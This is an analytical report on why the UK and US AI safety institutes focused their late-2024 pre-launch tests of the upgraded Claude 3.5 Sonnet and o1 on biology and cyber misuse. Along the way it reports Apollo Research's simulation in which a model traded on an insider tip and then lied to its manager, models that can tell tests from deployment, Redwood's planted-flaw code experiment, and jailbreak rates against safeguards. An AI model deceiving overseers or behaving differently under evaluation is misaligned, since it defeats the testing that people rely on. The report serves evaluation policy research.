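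Short access also explains the choice of established tests much better than it explains the focus on misuse. A short window favours whatever tests a team has ready. METR had only a week with GPT-4.5, but it specialises in long software tasks, not weapons or hacking. The joint tests themselves included machine-learning tasks, which measure autonomy. Short windows could lead to misuse testing only because most of the tests ready in late 2024 were about misuse, and the length of the window can't explain why they were. Somebody had decided months earlier which tests to build. The two public suites that US AISI used for biology and hacking had appeared only that summer, so a test did not need to be old to be ready.

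Short windows could still have influenced those earlier decisions. A team that expects three weeks with each model has good reason to build tests that take three days, and over a year it might accumulate mostly question sets and capture-the-flag tasks. But it could also have written quick tests of persuasion or deception, of whatever quality, so the expectation of short windows explains the format of the tests better than their subject.

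Testing just before launch may itself favour misuse evaluations, whatever the length of the window. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the practice to crash tests for cars and trials of medical devices, where the main danger begins when the product reaches the public. Pre-launch testing makes most sense for AI if the main risks come from malicious users or very wide adoption. It does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or use by the company's own staff. A tester asked to examine a model just before release will therefore ask first what the public could do with it, and would have the same reason to do so with six months' access as with six days'.

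## The case that mandate or available science decided, whatever the time

The two rival explanations are that the institutes built the tests their governments wanted, or that they built the tests people knew how to build. If either is right, the institutes chose what to test for before any testing window opened, and an extra month with each model would have done little to change those choices.

### What the British government set out to test

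The British agenda covered more than misuse from the start. In *AI Safety Summit introduction*, published before the Bletchley summit, the UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the two kinds of risk for leaders to focus on. Loss of control means that an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four areas for early evaluations: abilities that would help a malicious person, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control.

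The UK government published this list before any recorded testing of unreleased models. On 2 November 2023 it set the institute its first milestone, which was to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models. On 5 February 2024 the institute's chair announced in his third progress report that it had begun testing models before launch (Hogarth (2024), *AI Safety Institute*), so testing began at most 95 days after the milestone was set. A testing window can't have caused a list that was published before it opened. The officials who wrote the list knew that early access was coming, because Sunak had announced it in June 2023, and they may have guessed that it would be brief. But if they were planning around brief access, it is odd that they included effects on society, some of which they expected to study after launch from usage data and incident reports. Even a long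 testing window could not have provided usage data, because the models would not yet have been in use.

The institute restated its priorities twice in the following year. All three versions include safeguards and effects on society, but the other two areas changed.

| Date | Source | Misuse | Loss of control or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, acquiring weapons | Deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to people's attempts to intervene |
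| February 2024 | Hogarth | Chemical and biological capabilities, cyber offence | Self-replication, deceiving people, creating more powerful models |
| October 2024 | AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological capabilities, cyber offence | Carrying out sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight |

The institute narrowed its misuse heading to two subjects in the same three months in which it began testing unreleased models, so short windows could have influenced that change. The institute gave other reasons in its approach to evaluations, published four days after Hogarth's report. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said it had consulted industry and academics and wanted to work where it added most value. It chose risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had built up in-house capability or found a partner who had it. So even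 by its own account, what it tested depended partly on what it was able to test, and not only on how dangerous the risks were.

The October 2024 wording omits deception. It may only be a shorter summary of the same programme, but the omission fits what the institute went on to publish that autumn.

The AI Security Institute also explained in October 2024 how it chose its areas. It looked for critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, for areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and for work that others were not already doing. It used the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety as a guide to which risks were critical.

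Of these criteria, only government expertise clearly favours testing for misuse, specifically in biology and cyber. The founding paper had argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It had also warned that losing control of advanced systems could have permanent and catastrophic consequences, so a concern for the greatest harm would justify testing for deception at least as well as testing for help with hacking. Avoiding duplication doesn't settle much, because companies such as OpenAI already tested for catastrophic misuse, while private groups such as Apollo Research and METR were working on deception and autonomy.

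The British testers had promised to keep classified information out of the companies' models, so they could use their special knowledge only to design the tests, for instance to decide which steps of an attack mattered most. An institute that relied on this knowledge alone would have had a weaker case for choosing misuse evaluations than the founding paper implies.

### What the White House asked for

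American officials emphasised misuse more from the start, although their instructions also covered more than the tests that followed. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, President Biden told NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". These areas were examples, so NIST could add others.

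The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a powerful general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk. It gives three examples of such risks: the model could make it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. Of these areas, the order's instruction to build benchmarks mentions only biology and cyber, not deception.

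By June 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's director, had settled on an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. The phrase is from her slides, which NIST published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a presentation by its chief AI adviser. That was eleven weeks before the institute announced its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly explained the choice at the end of July in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She argued that protecting national security and public safety is a core function of government. She added that the institute could draw on defence and intelligence agencies for cyber, and on the departments responsible for homeland security, health and energy for biology.

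The better evidence that she meant it comes from work that had no testing window. A few days before the interview, the institute had released draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its seven objectives and 21 recommended practices are meant to stop people from deliberately using models for things like cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or faked images. The institute chose to focus on misuse even though it didn't need an unreleased model to write the guidance. Its mandate explains that choice far more easily than short access does.

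The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) gave the most detailed American instructions. In it, President Biden gave US AISI 180 days to seek voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to assess whether the models could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up biological or chemical weapons development, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The institute could add other risks. The memorandum also covered privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate", and assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

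Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore can't have determined what the institute tested on that model, although officials may have discussed drafts with the institute beforehand. It could have influenced the o1 tests six weeks later, but those tests added no new subjects. The White House was probably writing down, at least in part, what the institute already did.

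The memorandum also shows that officials expected testing to be fast. The Department of Energy had to finish its first nuclear and radiological evaluations within 30 days of receiving a suitable model, and the National Security Agency had to develop "rapid systematic" classified tests of cyber risks. Because speed was part of the mandate, the effects of mandate and time are hard to separate completely.

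Neither American text settles which kind of test to use. A request for "benchmarks" favours tests that a machine can score and rerun, but Biden left the institute free to choose between question sets, hacking challenges, red teaming and uplift studies. He also gave US AISI the unclassified testing and left the classified testing to other agencies. For biology and hacking, the institute then used public test sets that any university could have run. Kelly's argument about special government expertise explains why the institute tested biology and cyber, but not why it chose LAB-Bench and Cybench. The obvious reason for that choice is that both were available and quick to run.

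American priorities have since changed, for reasons unrelated to testing windows. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order. Trump's Executive Order 14409 concentrates on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a continuing shift away from concerns such as aligning AI with human values. The order, signed in June 2026, sets up a new benchmarking process for frontier models and gives instructions to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, according to DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026). If the mandate explanation is right, American testing should narrow toward cyber even if testers get more time.

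### What evaluators could measure

The other explanation starts with three things a tester needs in order to learn something from a score: a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, a comparison such as how well a human expert does, and an account of how a high score could lead to harm. Evaluators call this account a threat model or risk model. By 2024, biology and cyber had some version of all three, though none was perfect.

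The AI Safety Institute's February 2024 paper illustrates the difference well because it covers the institute's early work on several subjects. For biology, staff ran a series of models on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For cyber, the security company Trail of Bits broke an attack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and getting data out, and compared models with experts on each. For safeguards, the institute worked with the British company Faculty AI. Simple prompting defeated the safeguards at once, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

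These tests had obvious weaknesses. Trail of Bits relied on its experts' judgement, and nobody measured how novices did without AI help. But another team could have repeated the tests on a new model and compared the results.

The work on deception was a single demonstration. Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio in a text-only simulation. The model was told that insider trading is illegal, then that the company might go bankrupt, and then it received an insider tip about a merger. It traded on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it. The institute warned that this one example was not evidence of how often models would behave this way in real use.

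The 60% in microbiology and the 70% in the trading simulation support different conclusions. The microbiology figure is a score over 101 questions about one field, so it gives some idea of how the model would do on another question in that field. The trading figure is a rate within one invented scenario. With less pressure on the model, or a different tip, the rate might have been 20% or 95%, and nobody knew which version best resembled a real deployment. Apollo could have run the simulation a thousand more times during a testing window and measured the 70% more precisely, but that would not have helped it estimate how often the model would deceive people in real use.

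Another demonstration in the same paper tested whether people could use one AI system to supervise another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a strong model write code with deliberate flaws and asked a weaker model to find them. The weaker model missed about half. The research was useful, but the institute called it a proof of concept.

People at the institutes said openly that the science was immature. The British paper called evaluation a "nascent science" with virtually no established standards of best practice. In October 2024 the British institute still thought the science was too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe. The American institute's strategic vision of May 2024 listed underdeveloped testing methods and a lack of standard metrics among the problems the institute had to solve, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils Vision for New AI Safety Institute*.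 Kelly said in a July interview that many questions remained open about how the models work and which safeguards are most effective.

Most of these statements are about evaluation in general, including misuse. Irving's remark to TIME that the science could not confidently rule out all risks also covered the institute's biology and cyber tests. The science explanation therefore depends on a narrower claim, that tests for deception and loss of control were less developed than tests for misuse. The best support for that claim is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report said that companies and outside researchers had begun testing for abilities that might let a model escape human control, and had found rudimentary versions of several. For many of these abilities, however, widely accepted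 benchmarks were "still lacking". UK AISI provided the report's secretariat, so the report isn't entirely independent of the institute.

Bengio's group also concluded that existing systems could not undermine human control. An official who accepted this in 2024 could reasonably have tested biology first, even with excellent deception tests available, because a novice using a chatbot looked like the more immediate danger. That reason fits the mandate explanation better, since it comes from a judgement about which risks are urgent.

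The same report lists offensive cyber skills and AI development among the abilities that could help a system escape control. The institutes' hacking challenges and software tasks therefore gave some evidence about loss of control as well as misuse. They did not test whether a model would deceive or resist people if it had the chance. Evaluators call this a propensity, as opposed to a capability, and it is much harder to test. A model that doesn't lie during a test may be honest, or it may only lack a reason to lie in that scenario.

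Almost two years later the problem remains. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges the evidence mixed for some of the relevant properties and finds strategic deception only weakly plausible. It also notes that many evaluations do not clearly define what they claim to measure. Testing has become harder in one respect, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to experiments in which models could distinguish a test from real deployment. Such a model might behave well for the whole of a testing window, whether that lasts three days or three months. The report also lists detailed threat models among the things still missing for loss of control. UK AISI wanted its evaluations to follow specific pathways to harm, so a risk without a threat model was at a disadvantage however much time was available for testing.

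Available science explains testing choices much less well for effects on society. The AI Safety Institute had built a test for biased career advice. Staff invented profiles of teenagers, varied only their sex or their parents' occupations, and recorded which careers a model recommended. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. Such a test needs few resources, is easy to score, and has a built-in comparison. The institute warned that its summit demonstrations were not robust research, but the warning covered all of them, including those on misuse.

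So by early 2024 UK AISI had at least one quick test on a subject other than misuse, but the joint tests the following autumn included nothing comparable. A shortage of time or method doesn't explain the omission well. The institute's preference for the greatest harms explains it easily, since career advice can do far less harm than a biological weapon.

### How much of the missing science was missing time

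People who think time decided which tests were run have a good reply to those who think the available science did. A test takes months to build, so a lack of tests may only mean that nobody had the time to build them. The AI Security Institute designed its tests before access began, so its real deadline for a new one fell well before the testing window.

The British record supports this for the institute's first months. The government wanted an evaluation process in time for models due out in 2024, and testing had begun by 5 February, when the institute had about two dozen researchers. The founding paper had described a plan to implement existing evaluations rapidly while staff researched future ones. That was a sensible way to meet a deadline, and it filled the first round of tests with evaluations that already existed, so for that round it makes little difference whether one attributes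 the choice of tests to the deadline or to the available science.

By October 2024 the institute had existed for nearly a year, and its progress had been uneven. In February it had promised to build robust evaluations of whether AI agents could copy themselves and whether they could speed up AI development. The joint tests that autumn included software and AI development tasks. These were difficult to build, but a few months and some good engineers were enough because people knew how to go about it. Testers can check whether a program works and time human engineers on the same job.

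Studies of persuasion and psychological effects were at an intermediate stage. In February 2024 the institute was still setting up ethical oversight and data protection for research with human participants, and Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist in charge of the work on society, had only just been appointed. A few more months would have solved both problems, so lack of time is a fair explanation for why these studies were not ready early.

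More months would have helped less with testing for deception. The institutes already had people who understood the subject. Irving had led a team at Google DeepMind that worked on aligning powerful AI systems, and Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, was an inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods for making language models behave as people want. Far more researchers have worked on the problem since, and they still disagree about what a deception test measures. A large, well-funded push in 2023 might have produced a usable test by late 2024. But the problem has outlasted two years of effort, so the main obstacle was not a lack of time in the weeks before a launch, or even in the months before that.

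Mandate also influenced which science became available. The AI Safety Institute chose to pay partners for work on cyberattacks and jailbreaks, and those tests improved. If the British government had cared most about chatbots manipulating voters, its institute might have entered 2024 with a good set of persuasion tests and few biology tests. So when an institute commissioned a test itself, the test's existence is weaker evidence that available science decided what the institute evaluated.

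### Where the explanations part

All three explanations predict that the institutes would test biology and cyber in late 2024, so those tests don't show which one is right. Their predictions differ on what happened earlier, what other testers could do in the same period, and what would change under different conditions.

| Question | If short windows decided | If mandate decided | If available science decided |
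|---|---|---|---|
| When did the institutes settle their subjects? | Once access began, or earlier if they expected it to be short | Before access, in line with government priorities | As usable tests appeared |
| Would a ready-made, quick test on another subject have gone into the same window? | Yes | Only if the subject was a priority | Yes, if testers trusted its results |
| What happens without a launch deadline? | More subjects | The same subjects | The same subjects, in more depth |
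| What happens when a good new test appears but windows stay short? | Testers add it if it is quick | Testers add it if the subject is a priority | Testers add it |

The dates favour the mandate explanation, at least for biology and cyber, because both governments had named those subjects before the first known access to a model. The documents that named them also mention deception, which the tests left out. If mandate alone had decided the choice, the tests should have been broader. The mandate explanation therefore holds only if officials gave deception lower priority or nobody could test it well.

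UK AISI came close to testing the third question in April 2024, when it evaluated models that were already on the market and so had no launch deadline. According to the AI Security Institute, the exercise covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The joint tests six months later covered nearly the same subjects, which counts against the idea that the launch date alone kept other subjects out.

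The April exercise is an imperfect test of what the institute would do without a launch deadline. The institute was collecting baselines with the tests it had already built, so it would run the same suite, and it had already used its tests on an unreleased model. It also published the headline results just before a summit in Seoul, so staff may have had a different deadline. And Summerfield had been in his post for only a couple of months. The exercise does show that removing the launch deadline was not enough to add subjects quickly, but it can't show what a year of testing without deadlines would have done.

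The second question depends on what others managed to test on the same models, and private groups did test o1 for autonomy and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. The question is harder to answer for the institutes themselves, partly because UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results. In January 2025 TIME reported that the institute's researchers were also measuring how well models could manipulate users, which neither joint report covers. The institute may have run such tests on an unreleased model and kept the results private. If it did, the testing windows were less restrictive than the published reports suggest, and the institutes' choice of which tests to publish also needs explaining.

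## The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

The first joint test is the best case for comparing the three explanations with what testers did, because US AISI and UK AISI identified nearly all their test sets in a technical report and described many of their own mistakes. "Joint" is slightly misleading, since each institute ran its own tests in the same four areas, though they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results. NIST published a summary on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the launch.

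Before October, UK AISI already had some experience with a close relative of the new model. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's model card for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, which says that UK AISI tested a near-final version before launch and shared its results with US AISI. The post speculates that UK AISI had only very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better.

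### Ready-made tests and new ones

| Area | Tester | Test set | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | US AISI | LAB-Bench, 1,166 questions in the main results | Public since July 2024; US AISI added a new software toolkit |
| Biology | UK AISI | Not published | Not known |
| Cyber | US AISI | Cybench, 40 challenges | Public since August 2024 |
| Cyber | UK AISI | 47 challenges | 32 privately built beforehand, 15 public |
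| Software and AI development | US AISI | MLAgentBench, 9 of 13 tasks | Public since 2023 |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | 14 families of tasks | 8 adapted from METR, 6 from other public collections |
| Safeguards | US AISI | HarmBench, three categories of harmful request | Public since February 2024; US AISI built a new automatic grader |
| Safeguards | UK AISI | Criminal Activity, 46 of 115 requests | Privately built beforehand |
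| Safeguards | UK AISI | AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | Built by UK AISI and the company Gray Swan AI; partly public |
| Safeguards | UK AISI | HarmBench, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions | Public |

The institutes do not date the private tests, so "beforehand" is an inference, based mostly on the AI Security Institute's rule of finishing its designs before access begins. The report's reference list adds a small clue, since it records a visit on 21 July 2024, three months before the launch, to the website of the hacking competition that supplied the 15 public challenges.

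Neither institute mentions writing new tasks for this model. The new work went into supporting material for existing tasks, such as the biology toolkit, US AISI's grader, and the prompts that staff adjusted after trial runs. One would expect this if time was short. However, the tests were "established" only in the sense that they were ready to run. Cybench was at most twelve weeks old when Anthropic released the model, and US AISI still had to fix bugs in some of the benchmark's challenges. Nobody had much experience relating Cybench scores to real attacks.

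All four of US AISI's test sets were public, whereas UK AISI had written or commissioned about two-thirds of its cyber challenges. The length of the testing window can't explain this difference, because both institutes had a limited period with the same model and nothing suggests that UK AISI had much longer. UK AISI did, however, have a longer history of testing. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes an exercise it ran on released models in April 2024, when it had only ten private hacking challenges. The other 95 were public, and 83 of those were written for high-school students. By October it reported on 32 private challenges and had dropped the high-school ones. The time between testing windows seems to have affected the choice of cyber tests more than the length of a single window did.

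### Biology, published and unpublished

The questions in LAB-Bench resemble the desk work of a laboratory biologist. The five parts in US AISI's main results cover DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables from papers (244), figures from papers (181), laboratory protocols (108) and multi-step procedures for cloning DNA (33). US AISI considered the questions on sequences, protocols and cloning the most relevant to biological risk.

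The benchmark's creators had let human experts skip questions. US AISI made the models answer every question, so it gave the experts the credit that a random guess would earn on average for each question they skipped. For example, an expert who got 70 of 100 four-option questions right and skipped 20 would score 75%.

Compared with these adjusted scores, the new Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on protocols, cloning and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences, though only with the help of software. The human experts had used outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the model a Python environment with standard packages for analysing DNA. Staff ran several trials, read the logs and fixed the errors the model kept making. The toolkit significantly raised the model's scores on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning.

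US AISI also ran all eight parts of LAB-Bench without tools to reproduce the original scoring method. This added 801 questions, which a machine can answer and score quickly. A team with a ready-made test can thus produce more results on the same subject with little extra work.

None of these questions directly measured help with weapons. US AISI tested practical research skills and left out "unequivocally risky activities", giving knowledge of biological weapons as an example. It wrote that once models matched experts on multiple-choice questions, studies with people doing laboratory work would better indicate real-world effects.

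UK AISI also had biology findings but chose not to publish them. It probably had better test questions than LAB-Bench. Its April exercise used more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, some about how to automate laboratory work or pay others to do it. Models answered in their own words, and the institute compared their answers with those of experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. UK AISI may have tested the new Sonnet on an updated version of these questions, but it hasn't confirmed this.

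### Cyber and software: small differences

UK AISI's reviewers rated how much skill each hacking challenge required, on a scale from zero to six. Level one is the skill of a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as an ordinary software engineer, and level two is that of an apprentice with one to three years' professional experience. Levels five and six are the capabilities of states. Most of the 47 challenges were at levels one and two, a few were at three and four, and none were higher.

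| Test | New Sonnet | Best reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, technical non-expert (29 tasks) | 90% | 82% | Pass@10 |
| UK cyber, apprentice (14 tasks) | 36% | 29% | Pass@10 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% | Pass@10 |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 26.5% | 25.8% | Pass@1 |
| MLAgentBench (9 tasks) | 57% | 48% in the text, 46% in the results table | Average share of the best human improvement |
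| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | Pass@1 |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | Pass@1 |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | Pass@1 |

The cyber rows cover few tasks, and the differences in them are tiny. On the 14 apprentice challenges, the new Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% is five tasks to four. On Cybench it solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. The order reverses under Pass@1 scoring, and US AISI considered both differences smaller than the measurement error.

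The tests were more informative about the limits of all the models. None of them solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. More or longer attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped much. When US AISI counted only what the new Sonnet had solved within 50 messages instead of 100, the model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point. In UK AISI's tests, however, scores rose when staff repaired the faulty Python tool and added a missing detail to the prompt, and the institute thought further improvements were possible. An extra week would therefore have been better spent improving the software around the model than on longer runs.

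US AISI scored each MLAgentBench attempt on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is the best human result. The new Sonnet did better on average than its predecessor, which was the best reference model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It scored higher on six of the nine tasks. On one of the other three, making a language model produce text faster, it scored 10% and its predecessor scored 47%.

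UK AISI's software scores depend heavily on its averaging method, which counts each family of tasks equally, however many attempts it contains. Two-thirds of the new Sonnet's 12-point lead in general reasoning comes from one of six families, in which the model works out how profitable various activities are.

NIST's description of these British tests as privately developed is only partly true. The technical report lists an outside source for each of the 14 families. Eight came from METR, six of them from its private collection. The others came from GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants, from tasks that OpenAI had published, and from a website where people practise repairing broken Linux servers. UK AISI borrowed its software tests but wrote or commissioned most of its cyber tests. Its mandate may explain the difference, because hacking was a national security priority on which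 the institute could consult government experts. Another possible reason is that METR had already built good software tasks, so there was no need to repeat the work.

### Safeguards: old attacks on a new model

Both institutes found that the model's safeguards failed in most cases against known jailbreaks. US AISI scored the helpfulness of each answer to a harmful request from one to five. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks it tried, at least half the answers got a four or a five.

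Those scores came from an automatic grader that US AISI built for the exercise. The first version, a lightly modified public grader, often gave full marks to answers that staff didn't find very helpful. Staff revised it until it agreed better with their own marks on 50 examples. The final version exactly matched the staff mark on 32 of the 50 and was within one point on 47. It would probably agree with staff a little less on new examples, because they had tuned it on these 50. Staff had also marked the examples by intuition, without first writing a rubric.

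The grader ran on an unreleased "helpful-only" version of the new Sonnet so that it would not refuse harmful requests. This gave US AISI better access than an ordinary customer in at least this respect. The institutes do not state whether they also used this version to measure the model's biology or hacking skills, where refusals could hide ability.

UK AISI measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Its main attack, which it had tuned on the previous Sonnet, worked on 98.7% of HarmBench requests to that model and 77.8% of the same requests to the new one. With five tries at each request, the attack worked on 97.8% of requests to the new model. It did not make the new model noticeably worse at hard science questions, so an attacker would lose little by using it. In a separate test of the model as an agent with tools, an attack raised its compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

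The fall from 98.7% to 77.8% may have happened because Anthropic strengthened the safeguards or because the attack suited the old model better, a problem UK AISI warned about. The other attacks don't settle the question, since one worked better on the new Sonnet than on the old one and another worked much worse. The institute could have found out by tuning an attack on the new model. It had done this in its April exercise on released models, refining a separate attack for each model on some questions and then checking it on others, but it tuned none in October, with a launch approaching.

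This contrast is the best evidence in the exercise that time limited the testing, but it isn't conclusive. The old attacks worked so well that the testers may have seen little need for new ones. The missing work would not have changed the main conclusion, that a determined attacker could get past the safeguards, but it would have shown whether the safeguards were improving.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew on the biology and safeguard results to argue that a model that can match experts at manipulating DNA sequences, and whose safeguards fail against public jailbreaks, could help someone engineer a harmful agent. It thought such results would lead to a recall in any other industry. The safeguard half of the argument is well supported, but the biology half relies on one part of a multiple-choice test. The model did worse than experts on the protocol and cloning questions,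 which are closer to what an attacker would have to do in a laboratory.

### What the institutes left out

Some of the gaps that look like results of a short window had other causes. US AISI dropped four of the 13 MLAgentBench tasks because they came with little or no starter code. The agent would have spent much of each attempt building a first working version, when the aim was to see how well it could improve one. With a longer window, US AISI could have given the agent longer attempts, but it might still have preferred the nine tasks that tested improvement.

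UK AISI left out three of the nine areas of hacking skill it lists: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure. It wrote that automated tests are "fast and scalable" but that other methods might suit some of these areas better, and suggested uplift studies and expert probing for social engineering and malicious code. This explanation is about the limits of the available test methods. Social engineering depends on how a person responds over a whole conversation, which a test that asks the model to find a hidden flag can't measure. The institute had announced five months earlier that it was evaluating social engineering skills, so a few more weeks with the new Sonnet would probably not have produced a suitable method.

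The institutes also had too few difficult hacking challenges. They wrote that they would need harder tasks as models improved, and building those takes months. UK AISI has since built them, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a progression from capture-the-flag challenges to simulations of cyberattacks with many steps. By then, models had become too capable for the easier tasks. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they came to complete apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

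The institutes published no uplift study for this model, although UK AISI's unpublished biology work might include one. Short access is a better explanation for this than inexperience, because UK AISI wrote in May 2024 that it was already running such studies in chemistry and biology. A laboratory trial would not have fitted into the testing window, and a smaller computer-based study would have been hard to arrange.

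The choice of reference models may also reflect a lack of time. OpenAI had released o1-preview on 12 September, less than six weeks before the new Sonnet, and it was probably the most useful comparison available. US AISI ran it on LAB-Bench and Cybench but not on MLAgentBench, the slowest of its tests. UK AISI didn't run it at all, so "best reference model" in its results means the better of GPT-4o and the new Sonnet's predecessor. The cost of running o1-preview may also have deterred the institutes. Anthropic left the o1 models out of its own tables because they do a lot of computing before they answer, which makes comparison difficult.

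Both institutes ran the model as an agent in essentially one way, using a simple loop in which it reasons, acts and reads the result. Other designs might have produced higher scores. The institutes acknowledged that because testing time was limited, users "will likely discover additional techniques" for improving the model's performance and getting round its safeguards. They expected to reach firmer conclusions with more time, resources and agent designs. NIST wrote that extending the time and resources "could expand the scope of findings". Neither statement separates the effect of time from that of money and staff, and most of the improvements the institutes listed would deepen tests on the same four subjects.

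### Signs that time did not decide everything

UK AISI spent some of its limited time working manually on three hacking challenges that the model had failed. In one, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not complete the main part of the task, even with hints. In another, it sometimes identified the right weakness but failed to write working code, even after staff gave it the strategy and a partial program. In the third, it made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. In these three cases, a little human help did not reveal any ability that the automated tests had missed. Staff would have skipped this work if speed had been their only concern, but they used the time to learn more about hacking instead of starting on a new subject.

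The software tests don't fit the simplest version of the time explanation either, in which short windows pushed the institutes toward quick misuse tests. The institutes said they included them to follow the progress of AI in general, and because a model that can't mount a cyberattack might still help someone build another model that can. Only the second reason concerns misuse, and it does so rather indirectly. MLAgentBench was also slow, so a team choosing tests purely for speed would have dropped it first.

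Anthropic chose similar subjects for its own pre-launch tests, although it didn't depend on anyone else for access. The *Model Card Addendum* lists three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic tested the last two with capture-the-flag challenges and software engineering tasks, much as the institutes did. METR assessed the model separately. Anthropic also had a launch date, so its choices don't show what it would have tested with unlimited time. But the overlap suggests that the list of subjects came from ideas about catastrophic risk that companies and governments shared, and would have been much the same with more time.

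Anthropic went further than the institutes' published work on biology by assessing whether the model improved non-experts' performance on weapons-related tasks and by having people probe it by hand. It also tested the model's most distinctive new feature, operating a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. On OSWorld, a public set of everyday computer tasks, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22% when Anthropic allowed it more steps and improved the prompt, compared with about 72% for people.

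The joint report contains no test of computer use, and the institutes did not explain why. They may have lacked time, since their agents worked through text commands and would have needed a different setup to use screenshots. If they had only wanted a quick, ready-made test, though, they could have considered OSWorld, which already existed. They may also have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that computer use at this level did not change the main threats. Established tests are weak at covering new features in any case, because they were designed for what earlier models could do.

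Finally, the published report leaves out some of the tests. UK AISI's biology results are the known omission, and there are probably others. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024, six days before the Sonnet results came out, that UK AISI had already carried out "several joint testing exercises" with the US government and couldn't publish everything because results often contain sensitive material. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Misuse results are probably withheld more than others, because detailed results on weapons are the most dangerous to release. Misuse tests may therefore have made up a larger share of the October 2024 testing than the published report suggests.

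## The joint test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1, the full version of o1-preview, on 5 December 2024, 44 days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. The model reasons at length before it answers. The White House's memorandum came out between the two launches, but the institutes' staff, priorities and available tests can't have changed much in six weeks. Any difference between the two exercises is therefore more likely to come from the model, the access or the schedule.

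### What returned and what did not

US AISI again used LAB-Bench, Cybench and MLAgentBench. UK AISI again ran its 47 cyber challenges and 14 families of software and reasoning tasks, and again kept its biology findings private. The institutes also reused much of the write-up. NIST at one point calls o1 "the upgraded model", the phrase it had used for the new Sonnet, and a caption in the technical report mentions five attempts, although there were ten.

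| | Upgraded Sonnet, October | o1, December |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Complete runs of the tests | One, then a few corrections | Two |
| Reference models | Up to three | Up to four |
| MLAgentBench | 5 attempts per task, 60 messages each | 10 attempts per task, 100 messages or two hours of tool time each |
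| Expert work on cyber runs | UK staff coached the model through three failed challenges | Experts from three US agencies read transcripts |
| Launch to published summary | 28 days | 13 days |

The December tests did not cover safeguards, and the institutes did not explain why. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the version they tested lacked the full set of mitigations planned for the public release, but they listed this as a limitation on the results and did not connect it to the omission. It is a plausible reason, since there is little point in attacking unfinished defences. A lack of time is a weaker explanation, because known jailbreaks are among the quickest tests to rerun. In October, however, staff had also read many responses by hand to check the graders, and a team busy with other repairs may not have had people to spare. OpenAI may also not have wanted safeguards tested.

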